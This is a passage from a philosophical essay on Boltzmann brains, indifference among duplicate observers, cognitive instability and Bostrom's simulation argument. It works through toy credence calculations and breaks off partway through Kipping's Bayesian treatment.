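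A sceptic might point out that your evidence supports a more specific hypothesis, that you are a Boltzmann brain having exactly your present experiences. Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that it does, in the same way that seeming to see a cup of coffee supports the hypothesis that you are hallucinating coffee. But your credence in the general hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain should still fall.

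They are right about the likelihoods, as the toy comparison confirms. On Theory B, every ordinary observer has your evidence, but only one brain in a million does, so your evidence favours being ordinary by a million to one. What you should end up believing depends on where you start:

| Odds that you are a brain, given Theory B, before any evidence | Odds after your evidence | Credence in being a brain |
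|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 1 (all observers equally likely) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 100 (the illustrative odds above) | 1 to 100 million | 0.000001% |

Supporters of indifference start from the top row, because Theory B has a million brains for every ordinary observer. They can accept everything Dogramaci and Schoenfield say about the likelihoods and still conclude that, if Theory B is true, you are as likely to be a brain as not. The replies to traditional scepticism may justify a low credence in being a brain before you know what the world contains, but they don't obviously justify keeping it low once you suppose that the world is full of brains. Someone who accepts indifference and still insists that they are not a brain has to doubt Theory B. If your credence in Theory B is 90%, indifference makes your credence in being a brain at least 45%.

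Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore also argue against indifference itself. Let H be the hypothesis that the vast majority of observers with your evidence are brains. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If you are a brain, your experiences are random and reveal nothing about the universe. On that supposition, your credence in H should be below 1/2.
2. Given your evidence, indifference implies that you are more likely to be a brain if H is true than if it is false.
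3. By Bayes's rule, H must then be less probable if you are an ordinary observer than if you are a brain.
4. So even if you knew that you were an ordinary observer, your credence in H would have to stay below 1/2, whatever you saw.

They call this result absurd because an observer with reliable eyes should be able to see that the universe is full of brains.

The first premise is the weak point. Suppose the only options are Theory A, which has no Boltzmann brains, and the version of Theory B with a trillion, which makes H true. If you are a brain, Theory A is false, so H is certain. John Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, also denies that indifference has the absurd consequences, though he thinks the real sceptical worry is that your apparent scientific evidence is misleading, not that you are a brain. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026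 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues including Schoenfield, concedes that these results give no new reason to reject indifference.

### Giving deceived observers less weight

Without that argument, an opponent of indifference needs another reason to reject it and a rule to put in its place. Dogramaci and colleagues examine a rule that gives each deceived observer in a world less prior credence than each undeceived one, by a fixed discount. If the discount is 0.1, your credence in being a brain on Theory B is:

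(1,000 × 0.1) / (1,000 + 1,000 × 0.1) = 1/11

They support such a bias by looking at why we trust our senses. One common answer is that nobody could inquire into anything without trusting them. That gives you a reason to trust your own senses, but no reason to think that other people aren't deceived. If you accept indifference, though, you can be confident that you are undeceived only if you are confident that most of your duplicates are undeceived too. Suppose engineers were close to being able to put people in vats. Someone who accepted indifference and rejected scepticism would have to be confident that the project would fail, or that humanity would end first, however well the work was going.

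The bias also has drawbacks. A modest discount stops helping once there are enough brains. With a trillion brains, a discount of 0.1 leaves you 99% confident that you are one of them. In Carroll's long-lived universe, the discount would have to be so extreme that you would in effect be ignoring the brains altogether.

Dogramaci and colleagues also find a conflict with ordinary beliefs about chance. Suppose one person lives on Monday, in a green room, and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a person is born on Tuesday in a white room under green light and takes the walls to be green. If it lands tails, the person born on Tuesday is in a room that really is green. Nobody else ever exists. Give heads and tails 1/2 each, and divide each half among that world's people as SSA would, with a discount of 0.1 for the deceived person:

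P(Monday and heads) = 1/2 × 1 / 1.1 = 20/44

P(Monday and tails) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 11/44

If you learn that it is Monday, your credence in heads becomes 20/31, or about 65%, although the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Combining the bias with SIA removes this conflict. The credence taken from the deceived person then goes to the possibility that you never existed, and the Monday person gets the same credence whichever way the coin lands.

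It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Suppose you press a button that you know will shine red light on a white wall. If anyone whose experience misrepresents the wall is deceived, the discount could make you confident that the wall is really red. Dogramaci and colleagues say it would be circular to instead count people as deceived when the beliefs that are rational for them are badly wrong, because the rule is meant to determine which beliefs are rational.

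### If no process placed you anywhere

Every rule so far assumes that there is a correct way to divide your credence. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Brian Weatherson (2005) objected that Elga's principle treats uncertainty as risk, which roughly means treating a question without known chances as if it had them. Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no rule of rationality fixes these credences beyond requiring them to be consistent.

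Her argument starts by distinguishing superficially from purely self-locating uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm, you may wonder whether it is six or seven o'clock. She calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating because it is really about the world, though it seems to be about your location in time. In any one possible world you woke at a single time, which your body's biology determined. Dr. Evil may know every fact about the world, including where both men are, and still not know which one he is. She calls this uncertainty purely self-locating, and points out that no process put him in one place rather than the other.

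The difference matters because of a version of Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you drop a needle on a wooden floor and want the probability that it crosses a crack between the boards. You get one answer if you treat all angles of the needle as equally likely, and another if you treat all distances between its top and bottom, measured across the boards, as equally likely. The right answer depends on how you drop the needle. All angles are equally likely if you drop it blindly, but not if you aim at the cracks. Indifference among duplicates also assumes a way of dividing up the possibilities, because it gives each conscious observer an equal share. You could instead give equal shares to equal amounts of body mass, so that heavier duplicates got more. An experiment could show which division works for the needle, but no process assigned you to a body, so nothing could make one division of the duplicates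 correct and the other wrong.

Adlam uses the same distinction against Elga. When only one of Al and his duplicate wakes, the coin determines which, so the waking person's credence about who they are should match the coin's chances, but when both wake, the coin doesn't determine which one you are. Elga takes the credence you would have after learning that one of two combinations of coin result and identity is true, and uses it as your conditional credence before you learn this. Adlam denies that this is valid when the new information turns purely self-locating uncertainty into the superficial kind.

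She argues that betting doesn't settle the question either. Suppose you and all your duplicates bet on whether you are Boltzmann brains. To maximise the group's total winnings, you should give all duplicates equal weight. But most Boltzmann brains would vanish before they could spend anything, so you might reasonably care only about the winnings of people who last, and all bet that you are not Boltzmann brains. On her view, the credences behind these bets express only how much you care about each duplicate.

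The hardest objection for Adlam concerns cases close to certainty. If none of your duplicates is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one in a thousand is, it seems you should still be nearly certain, but her view allows any credence. She replies that the certainty in the first case rests on a claim that involves no self-location, namely that experiences like yours are incompatible with being a simulation. That claim is plainly false in the second case, so the two cases are less similar than they seem.

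This reply doesn't cover Boltzmann brains. On Theory A, no brains exist, so you can be certain that you are not one, even though a brain could in principle have your experiences. If we add one brain with your evidence to the 1,000 ordinary people, her view allows you to be almost sure that you are the brain. That is hard to believe, even if we can't point to a process that makes it wrong.

Her position allows you to be confident that you are an ordinary person, but it equally allows you to be confident that you are not. It also creates a problem for science. She accepts that learning something purely self-locating should never change your credence in a theory of the world. In a universe so large that you had duplicates before you measured the cosmic background radiation, you learn only which of them you are when you get a reading of 2.7 kelvin. Bostrom's solution to the problem of the two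 temperatures would then fail.

### Are the brains conscious?

Bradford Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, questions whether Boltzmann brains have experiences. The cosmological theories predict only how matter is arranged. To infer that you have conscious duplicates, we need phenomenal internalism, the view that under our laws of nature, two systems in the same internal physical state have the same experience. Saad suggests that consciousness may instead require something outside the brain that no Boltzmann brain has. If so, knowing that you are conscious is enough to know that you aren't one. On Theory B, all 1,000 observers with your evidence would then be ordinary. The disordered brains wouldn't be observers either, so SSA would no longer penalise the theory.

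Suppose a Boltzmann brain is in exactly the state that your brain is in when you see a blue triangle. Internalism implies that it experiences a blue triangle too, but it is hard to say what connects the brain to that shape and colour, since it has never encountered a blue triangle and has no body to respond to one. Saad offers one answer, which he calls the simple tracking theory. According to this theory, a brain state produces an experience of something only if it plays the right role in the system and would vary with that thing under suitable conditions. Your brain states meet these conditions, but a Boltzmann brain's states track nothing, so on this theory it would not experience a blue triangle.

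But chance can also form a brain with a body and some orderly surroundings, and on most theories that predict countless Boltzmann brains, such "Boltzmann creatures" would still outnumber ordinary observers. A creature's brain can track its surroundings if they are large enough. Saad could require a history of natural selection, which would rule out creatures in anything much smaller than a planet millions of years old. The remaining creatures would probably have orderly experiences and many true beliefs about their surroundings. But they would be wrong about the stars, so they could not trust the astronomy that supports the theory.

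Saad therefore explores a more radical view, on which the laws that link matter to experience take the whole universe as their input and assign experiences in whatever way best combines simplicity with the amount of knowledge in the world. Making vast numbers of deluded creatures conscious would do badly by this standard, so the laws would leave them unconscious. It may seem bizarre that your experience could depend on the state of distant galaxies, but Saad replies that physicists already accept fundamental laws that apply to the state of the universe as a whole.

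Saad admits that his proposal requires a coincidence that needs explaining. Of all the laws that could link matter to experience, ours would have to be among those that make Boltzmann observers unconscious. He compares this to the apparent fine-tuning of the physical constants for life. He points out that physical remedies often need fine-tuning too, and Page's narrow window for the rate of vacuum decay is a clear example. Saad suggests that a designer, or a higher law that favours worlds with knowledgeable observers, could explain both kinds of fine-tuning. A multiverse in which the laws of consciousness varied would not help, because most observers would then live where those laws allow conscious Boltzmann brains. Without a designer or such a higher law, the coincidence remains unexplained.

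But Saad notes that the structure of people's experiences corresponds to the structure of their brain activity, which arguably supports internalism. The more closely the two match, the harder it is to believe that a brain in exactly your state would feel nothing just because its surroundings were different.

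## Can a theory be rejected because believing it undermines the evidence for it?

If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of cosmology record nothing, yet those memories are your only reason to think that such brains are common. Believing a theory on which most observers like you are fluctuations therefore removes your reason for believing it. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert.

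### Carroll's argument

Cosmologists often argue more simply that in such a universe they would probably be Boltzmann brains, that they are not, and that our universe is therefore not like that. Carroll thinks this is not quite right, and explains why with a conversation between two scientists. One is unworried because she has arms and legs and can detect the cosmic microwave background. Her colleague replies that random fluctuations also produce people with arms, legs and offices, and stray radiation that happens to enter their telescopes. Feynman's test of looking again does not help her, because most observers who remember looking twice are fluctuations too.

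Your data show that you are not a Jovian or a confused brain, but they do not show that you are an ordinary observer. Carroll, like Hartle and Srednicki, therefore does not count Jovians or confused brains against a theory. He compares you only with observers who have exactly your data, and divides your credence about which one you are equally among them. He credits this rule to Neal, whose own version does not include the equal division. Under Carroll's rule, only the 1,000 brains that share your evidence count against Theory B.

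One escape, which Srednicki and Hartle allow, is to choose a xerographic distribution that gives all the probability to ordinary observers. Carroll says this "seems like cheating". Unlike his own rule, which sorts observers by the data they have, it sorts them by a fact that none of them can check. It would also be hard to decide which observers count as ordinary. Some fluctuations are as large as a galaxy, and people living in one might work out the laws of physics fairly accurately. Other observers would be fooled only until the background radiation vanished from their telescopes. Many ordinary people have false memories and wrong ideas about physics, yet it would be odd to exclude them.

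Carroll's argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that on theory T, nearly all observers with exactly your data are fluctuations.
2. Nothing in your data distinguishes you from them, and you have no good reason to give yourself better odds than theirs. So if T is true, you are almost certainly a fluctuation.
3. A fluctuation's memories and its knowledge of physics have no reliable connection with the world beyond its immediate surroundings.
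4. Your reasons for believing T consist of such memories and such knowledge.
5. So if you believe T, you should also believe that you have no good reason to believe it.
6. Therefore T cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

The argument does not assume "I am not a Boltzmann brain." Its second step depends on indifference among duplicates, so anyone who rejects that principle need not accept it. Carroll's complaint that it would be cheating to favour ordinary observers does not settle the matter, because dividing credence equally among duplicates is also an assumption we bring to the data.

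### What follows if a theory cannot be justifiably believed

Carroll also recommends that cosmologists give such theories a prior of zero, or very close to it, and change any model that turns out to be unstable. He admits that we might nevertheless live in a fluctuation, and that no evidence could noticeably lower the probability that we do.

That admission leaves a gap, because step 6 is about what a person could have good reason to believe, and a universe can have features that nobody in it has good reason to believe in. If Boltzmann brains do dominate, cosmologists who follow Carroll's advice will be wrong and will never find out. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* recounts an example from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, a conspiracy theory in which some group manipulates all your evidence, including your evidence about the manipulation. You could never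 have evidence-based reasons to believe this theory, but if it were plausible on other grounds and explained what you see, it might deserve more than a tiny credence.

Carroll's argument could support three attitudes to a brain-dominated theory. You could refuse to accept it, meaning that you don't build on it and you look for a replacement. Carroll's practical reason, that living with such a theory is "no way to go through life", supports this directly. You could suspend judgement, but under indifference, giving credence 1/2 to the version of Theory B with a trillion brains means giving almost 1/2 to being a brain. You would then have to doubt all your memories. Or you could hold, as Carroll does, that the theory is improbable. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it needs a reason to think the theory false. Page offers one when he argues that Bayes's rule is enough to reject such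 theories.

Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, raises a different worry about the near-zero prior. The rationale for this prior should apply to any world with vast numbers of deceived observers, including worlds where people create them on computers. Suppose we connect such a computer to sensors so that it creates a huge number of deceived people if a nuclear war starts, and otherwise does nothing. If we are certain that deceived people will never be the majority, we should expect either that something will always prevent us from building the system or that building it will prevent nuclear war. Both are absurd. Carroll could instead give a near-zero prior to every world where such a majority might arise, but this would rule out many worlds where nobody ever creates one.

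Elga calls this worry far from decisive. Carroll could try to limit his rule to chance fluctuations, but his reason for the rule is that someone who believed such a theory could not trust their own evidence, and that applies equally to people deceived by a computer.

### Working through the loop

Suppose that ordinary astronomy makes you 90% confident in the trillion-brain version of Theory B. Without astronomy, your credence would be 10%. You might then reason like this:

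1. You trust the physics, so your credence in Theory B is 90%.
2. On Theory B, 99.9% of the observers with your evidence are brains, so your credence in being a brain is also about 90%.
3. A brain's memories of astronomy are worthless. You throw yours out, and your credence in Theory B falls back to 10%.
4. Your credence in being a brain falls to 10% as well. You now have little reason to distrust your memories, so you take them back and return to the first step.

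Sinan Dogramaci tried to break this loop in a 2020 paper that Elga discusses. Suppose you see an apple and then learn that you have probably taken a drug that makes people hallucinate apples. You should doubt that the apple is there, because your belief about the drug does not depend on seeing the apple. But your belief that you are a Boltzmann brain would depend entirely on science, so you can't use it to discard the science. Dogramaci concluded that you may go on trusting science, accept that the universe contains countless Boltzmann brains, and still deny that you are one. Elga agrees that it would be unreasonable to be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but points out that you might instead conclude that something else has gone wrong with your evidence.

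To work out how far you should trust evidence that casts doubt on itself, Elga proposes *bracketing*. If you discover that someone may be a liar, you stop accepting what they tell you, but you can still learn from the fact that they said it. Elga recommends treating your own memory in the same way:

credence in X = P(X | you have these apparent memories)

Here P is the credence you would have if you set aside your trust in those memories. He explains the rule with a story adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Travellers can reach Shangri-La by route A or route B. Everyone who takes route A receives a false memory of route B on arrival. An acolyte chooses by tossing a fair coin, takes route B, and sings about peace on the way. Once inside, she can't rely on her memory of the route, so her credence in route B should be 1/2. She can still be confident about the song, because nobody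 tampers with that memory. If only 30% of those who take route A receive the false memory, her apparent memory of route B is some evidence:

P(route B | she remembers route B) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%

His second example is a closer match for the loop. You take a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then look at the label. It seems to say that the drug is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have no reason to trust it. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga's later paper, works through three versions of this case:

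- If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make the label look wrong, you should now be certain that you took it. You don't need to be able to read labels to conclude this, because you would never have had this experience without the drug.
- If many other mishaps were equally likely to produce the experience, such as a printing error or some other hallucinogen, you should think that something is wrong without being confident about what.
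- If Labelscramble produces a hundred random characters, while a printing error always produces the name of a real drug, the label is very strong evidence that you did *not* take Labelscramble. Random characters would almost always be gibberish.

None of these versions is circular. Your experience can be evidence that your eyes are deceiving you, even if the experience happens to be accurate.

We can do the same calculation for brains. Suppose you give Theories A and B equal prior weight. You give all other deceptions, such as conspiracies and very realistic dreams, a thousandth as much weight in total, and you assume that one in a hundred of them would produce your evidence. That evidence includes memories of astronomical findings that favour B. If B is true, ordinary people are certain to have such memories, and one brain in a million has them by chance. If A is true, astronomers could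 make these findings only by a fluke. The table uses two values for the chance of that fluke.

| Possibility | Prior weight | Chance of your evidence | Credence if a fluke has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Credence if it has a 1 in 1 billion chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true, and the findings are a fluke | 1 | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 billion | 98.9% | 0.009% |
| B is true, and you are ordinary | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |
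| B is true, and you are a brain | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Some other deception | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 90.9% |

The calculation assumes only that you have your memories, not that they are accurate, so you don't have to retract any assumption afterwards. With the weaker evidence, you should believe that the universe is small and that the astronomers were unlucky. With the stronger evidence, you should believe that someone or something is deceiving you, but probably not that you are a Boltzmann brain.

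These numbers assume, as SSA does, that you start as a random member of all observers, and Elga acknowledges that his model does too. SIA would multiply B's weight by its trillion observers and A's by 1,000. Even with the weaker evidence, being a brain would then be about a million times more probable than living an ordinary life on Theory A. That conclusion is alarming, but it doesn't create a loop. Similarly, if you reject indifference and are sure that you are ordinary even on Theory B, you can accept B without instability.

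If this is right, Carroll's step 5 is hasty. The content of your memories may be completely unreliable, but the fact that you have them can still be evidence for one theory over another.

In 2024, Elga himself was less confident about what bracketing could achieve. To assess the brain hypothesis, you have to set aside your trust in almost all your memories and most of your beliefs about the world, and he doubted that anyone could say what credences would remain. The prior weights in the table are invented. Elga also thought it almost as crazy to conclude that you are the victim of some unidentified deception as to conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain. He tentatively concluded that appealing to instability does not solve the problem. The later paper argues only that no plausible set of assumptions produces a loop. It does not use the bracketing rule or settle how we should respond to cosmological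 evidence.

Avni's view is at the opposite extreme from Carroll's. According to Pittard, Avni thinks that someone with strong apparent evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains should believe that they probably are one, even though this belief defeats the evidence. Avni assumes that an ordinary observer with such evidence should accept what it seems to show. Pittard rejects that assumption because an ordinary observer can be deceived in some other way.

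### When the evidence about the science is the problem

Pittard makes those other deceptions the centre of a new sceptical argument. He agrees that you shouldn't think you are probably a brain, but he denies that this removes the threat. Suppose you seem to remember that cosmologists agree that their best models predict a universe in which most of your duplicates are brains. There are three possibilities:

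- The prediction is true. By indifference, you are then probably a brain, and your picture of the world is worthless.
- Cosmologists do agree on this, but the prediction is false.
- The prediction is false, and cosmologists do not agree on it either. Your memories of their agreement come from a dream, a conspiracy or something similar.

You can keep trusting your general picture of the world only if you put most of your credence in the second possibility. But the stronger the evidence appears, the harder it is to believe that so many careful scientists have gone wrong. In the table, deception becomes a more likely explanation than the astronomers' fluke once the chance of a fluke falls below 1 in 100,000.

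Pittard supports this with an example about coins. You collect a hundred coins from your change, your sofa and public fountains, take them into the woods and toss each one once. They all land tails. The probability that a hundred fair coins all land the same way is 1/2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Suppose your credence that you were dreaming or being manipulated had been only one in a trillion, and that one in a million such deceptions would include a result like this. Deception would still be about 600 billion times more probable than luck. Pittard thinks other explanations, such as a trickster who controlled the coins, are arguably even more far-fetched.

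David Wallace has argued that a low prior for sceptical scenarios should protect our trust in scientific evidence. Pittard replies that if the evidence was very improbable on every hypothesis, the probability that you are deceived *given* this evidence can be high even though the prior probability that you are deceived *and* have this evidence is tiny. In the table, the other deceptions start with a thousandth of the weight of Theory A and still end up at 91%.

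He concedes that the present evidence is too weak to have this effect. Cosmologists still disagree about the standard model, and it would not be very surprising if its predictions about the far future were wrong. His argument would apply if the evidence became as strong as our evidence for other galaxies. Even then, someone could reject the prediction on philosophical grounds, for instance by denying that Boltzmann brains are conscious or by believing that God would end the universe before they formed.

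It is hard to see how astronomical evidence alone could become that strong, because astronomers observe the past and Boltzmann brains would form in the far future. Suppose that Theory A agrees with Theory B about everything up to now, except that in A the vacuum will decay before the brains can form. Astronomers would make the same findings whichever theory was true, so those findings would not be a fluke if A were true. If their probability given A is 1, your credence in A comes out at about 99.999%. The pressure that Pittard describes would have to come from physics that ruled out every such alternative.

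Maggiani builds on a similar idea. Physicists often treat a solid as a continuous material, which works well at large scales but gives infinite answers at very short distances, because solids consist of atoms. They call a theory with this kind of limited range an effective theory. Maggiani proposes that ΛCDM is one too, and that its range does not extend to the immense times at which Boltzmann brains would outnumber us. We could then keep the model's whole account of the observable universe without needing Carroll's special rule.

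The comparison is imperfect, since we have independent evidence of atoms, whereas part of the reason to expect ΛCDM to fail in the far future is that we dislike its predictions. But physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity, which is by itself a good reason not to extrapolate the model over e^(10^66) years. Also, on Maggiani's proposal, our mistake is an error in extrapolation, which is far more ordinary than a false memory of modern science.

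### Memory, entropy and the past

Other claims besides the theory that leads to Boltzmann brains also rely on memory. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) argues that reasoning about Boltzmann brains, memory and the growth of entropy is often circular. The paper focuses on a version of the Boltzmann brain argument that uses the laws of statistical physics and does not depend on how long the universe lasts.

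These laws make no distinction between past and future. If all you know is that entropy is low now, they imply that it will probably be higher later, and also that it was probably higher *earlier*. On that reasoning, the present order is a fluctuation, and so are your memories. The argument uses three inferences:

- present data + laws → you are probably a fluctuation
- present data + past data → laws
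- present data + reliable memory → past data

The second inference needs past data because a law relates the state of the world at one time to its state at another. An experimenter must know how an experiment began as well as how it ended, and only records and memories can show how it began. You can therefore establish the laws if your memory is reliable, but in that case you are not a fluctuation. Unless you assume that it is reliable, you have no evidence for the laws on which the argument that you are a fluctuation depends.

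Wolpert and colleagues argue that the charge of instability refutes one argument for the brain hypothesis but not the hypothesis itself, because a circular argument fails to establish its conclusion even if that conclusion is true. This confirms the gap in Carroll's reasoning by a different route.

They also claim that the usual belief about the past has the same formal structure as the brain hypothesis. To work out how entropy has changed, you must take its value as known for at least one time. If you choose the present, you get the brain hypothesis. If you choose the Big Bang, when entropy was very low, you get the Past Hypothesis, on which entropy has risen ever since and our records are broadly trustworthy. Wolpert and colleagues also consider the year 1000. Entropy would then have risen since that date but would probably have been higher before it, so we could trust records of the Norman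 conquest but not those of the Roman Empire. The laws of statistical physics give no reason to choose one of these dates over another.

They do not favour any of the three, and say that the choice must depend on Bayesian reasoning with some prior over possible laws. So the formal similarity does not make the hypotheses equally reasonable, but it does mean that anyone who prefers the Big Bang needs a prior that favours it.

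Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, argues that no principled prior will do this if the laws are symmetric in time. Dogramaci grants that you know you have hands, that there is a cat in the room and that you did not pop into existence a few seconds ago. This rules out your being an isolated brain, but not your being in what the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen calls a Boltzmann bubble, an orderly region that formed as a fluctuation, with fossils but no dinosaurs. Chen defines the bubble hypothesis so that it predicts our present evidence as well as the Past Hypothesis does, so the evidence can't decide between them. Chen also argues that the bubble hypothesis is no less simple.

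A supporter of the Past Hypothesis could still say that it deserves a higher prior. Dogramaci objects that if any consistent prior is acceptable, belief in a flat Earth would be acceptable too. Another way out is to suppose that the fundamental laws distinguish past from future, but Dogramaci finds it odd to reach such a concrete scientific conclusion only to avoid scepticism. Carroll's advice to discard a cosmological model because it is cognitively unstable raises the same doubt.

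### Stability and typicality as separate tests

Carroll's test is whether observers could trust their reasons for believing a theory, while a test of typicality is whether we are the kind of observer that the theory makes common. A theory can pass one and fail the other. If none of Theory B's billion brains shared your evidence, you could believe the theory without doubting your memory, even though you would be extremely untypical of its observers. Your experience would be perfectly typical if they all shared it, but Carroll's problem would then be at its worst.

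In *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025), Shimon applies both tests to ΛCDM and finds that the result depends on how we describe the universe. In the usual description, space expands and particle masses stay fixed. In the alternative, the comoving frame, space as a whole stays the same size while masses grow and bound objects such as planets and brains shrink. Cosmologists already use this frame for calculations. Shimon thinks observations cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

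In the expanding description, a one-kilogram brain forms at a fixed rate of about e^(−5 × 10^68), so an ever-growing space produces infinitely many. Even a generous estimate allows only about 10^33 ordinary observers, and this description fails both tests. In the comoving description, a brain's mass grows over time, so brains become ever less likely to form, and the expected number over the whole future is far below one. Shimon finds the same contrast for brains that appear briefly through quantum uncertainty, like Page's. The comoving description passes both tests, and Shimon concludes that we should prefer it.

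Shimon's conclusion that the brains disappear conflicts with the claim that the two descriptions are equivalent, because a change of description can't alter whether a brain forms somewhere. In Carroll's estimate, the rate at which brains form depends on the ratio of a brain's energy to the temperature of its surroundings. A consistent change of units would multiply both by the same factor and leave the rate unchanged. Shimon lets the mass grow but calculates a new temperature from the geometry of static space, which gives zero if space is flat, and this is why the brains disappear. If the two descriptions are equivalent, they contain the same observers, and neither test can favour one over the other.

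## By the same rules, are you probably simulated?

The rules for dividing credence among observers apply to simulated people as well as to Boltzmann brains. In 2003 Bostrom used one of these rules to argue that you should take seriously the possibility that you live in a simulation. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that philosophers have since begun to treat this as somewhat probable rather than merely as a sceptical fantasy.

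### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom assumes that a mind depends on the computation a brain carries out, not on what the brain is made of. He estimates that simulating one human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Simulating everyone who has ever lived would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations in total, if their surroundings need only enough detail to convince them. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so even on the highest estimate it could simulate all of those people's lives in about a millionth of a second.

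An *ancestor simulation* is a simulation that an advanced civilisation runs of its own history, or of variations on it, with conscious people inside. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

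His argument uses a formula for the share of such people who are simulated:

f = pN / (pN + 1)

Here p is the share of civilisations that reach maturity, and N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs. So there are, on average, pN simulated histories for every original one.

Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 matures, one in 1,000 of those runs simulations, and each that does runs a billion, which would take a single planet-sized computer about 17 minutes. N is then a million and pN is 1,000, so f is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. For f to fall to a half, only one civilisation in a billion could be running simulations.

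So far the argument has been about populations and has said nothing about you. Bostrom told Carroll, in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, a podcast interview, that anthropic reasoning enters only at the last step. That step relies on what he calls a "bland indifference principle":

P(you are simulated | a share f of people with human-type experiences are simulated) = f

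Bostrom restricts his indifference principle to cases where you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely to be simulated than other people's. He compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effect. If you know only that 60% of people carry it, your credence that you carry it should be 60%. Unlike Elga's principle for Dr. Evil, Bostrom's covers people whose experiences merely resemble yours.

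It does not follow that you are probably simulated. If you are 70% confident that civilisations nearly always die out or lose interest in running simulations, your credence in being simulated need only be about 30%. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, and in 2008 he put the probability of being simulated at around 20%. When Carroll asked him whether we probably are, he answered, "I tend to punt on that question."

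### A fault in the formula

The formula contains a mistake that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that it counts histories as if they all contained the same number of people. If a simulated history contains *h* people on average and an original one contains *H*, the correct formula is:

f = pNh / (pNh + H)

Carlsmith gives an extreme example with two civilisations. One has only 10 people before it matures, and it then runs 1,000 simulations of its short history. The other has a billion people and never runs any. Half of the civilisations mature, and those that do run an average of 1,000 simulations, so the original formula puts the simulated share of people at 500/501. But there are 10,000 simulated people and just over a billion ordinary ones, so the true share is about one in 100,000.

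Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that civilisations that never run simulations don't have vastly more people before maturity than those that do. They show that the argument holds if the ratio is at most a million to one. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail. A world of 20 billion people would take about 100 million years to reach that total.

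The other repair uses what you know about your place in history. Suppose everyone is ranked by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, and your rank is one billion. Any history with such a processor and at least a billion births has exactly one person of your rank, however long it lasts. Counting people of that rank is then the same as counting histories, so the original formula works again.

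The abstract of *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in both repairs, found during an attempt to write them in formal logic. It describes the corrected versions as valid but much less impressive, partly because the original wording depends on vague terms of size. In the numerical case above, "almost no civilisations run simulations" sounds true because only one in a million does, but 99.9% of people would still be simulated.

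### Why an orderly life is no defence

SSA penalised Theory B for its disordered observers, but Theory S has none. Its 1,000 ordinary people and its billion simulated ones all share your evidence:

P(E | S) = 1,000,001,000 / 1,000,001,000 = 1

Theory A also gives your evidence a likelihood of 1, so if you start with equal credence in A and S, you end with equal credence. Narrowing the reference class doesn't change this. SIA multiplies the odds on S by the number of observers in S, which gives 1,000,001 to 1.

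| Rule | Credence in S against A | Credence in being simulated, given S | Overall credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, all observers in the class | 50% | 99.9999% | 50% |
| SIA | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.9998% |

The middle column follows from indifference among duplicates, which both rows assume. Dogramaci and Schoenfield's reply to the Boltzmann brain argument doesn't help here. In Theory S a simulated person is certain to have experiences as coherent as yours, so your evidence doesn't change the odds, and you can be confident of being ordinary only if you were confident before considering that evidence.

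This depends on how well the simulations work. Suppose that only one simulated person in 1,000 has a world as orderly as yours, while the rest keep noticing glitches. The likelihood of your evidence on Theory S is then about 0.001, and under SSA your credence in S falls to about 0.1%. Carroll suspects that most simulations would be of poor quality, because those take the fewest resources to run. Bostrom replied that the simulators' purposes also matter, and the most common purposes may need more than the minimum of detail.

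Even here, orderliness is evidence only against the theory. If the version with glitches is true, a million simulated people and 1,000 ordinary ones still have the same evidence as you, so you are 99.9% likely to be simulated.

SIA's preference for S also looks less secure outside the toy comparison. Shulman and Xu argued in 2021 that SIA should make us favour the hypothesis that a powerful civilisation is devoting vast resources to simulating people at our stage. Carlsmith thinks SIA would favour even more strongly the hypothesis that a civilisation is obsessed with simulating this exact moment of your life. Partly for this reason, he is cautious about applying SIA to the real world at all.

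### Kipping's limit of one half

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objected to popular claims that we are almost certainly simulated because he thought they took for granted that simulations exist. He combined Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious people, and compared it with the hypothesis that somebody does.

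On the second hypothesis, one original civilisation creates λ simulated realities. A share *q* of those create λ more each, and so on down to a lowest level that lacks the computing power to continue. If λ is 10, *q* is one half and there are four levels including the original, the number of simulated realities is:

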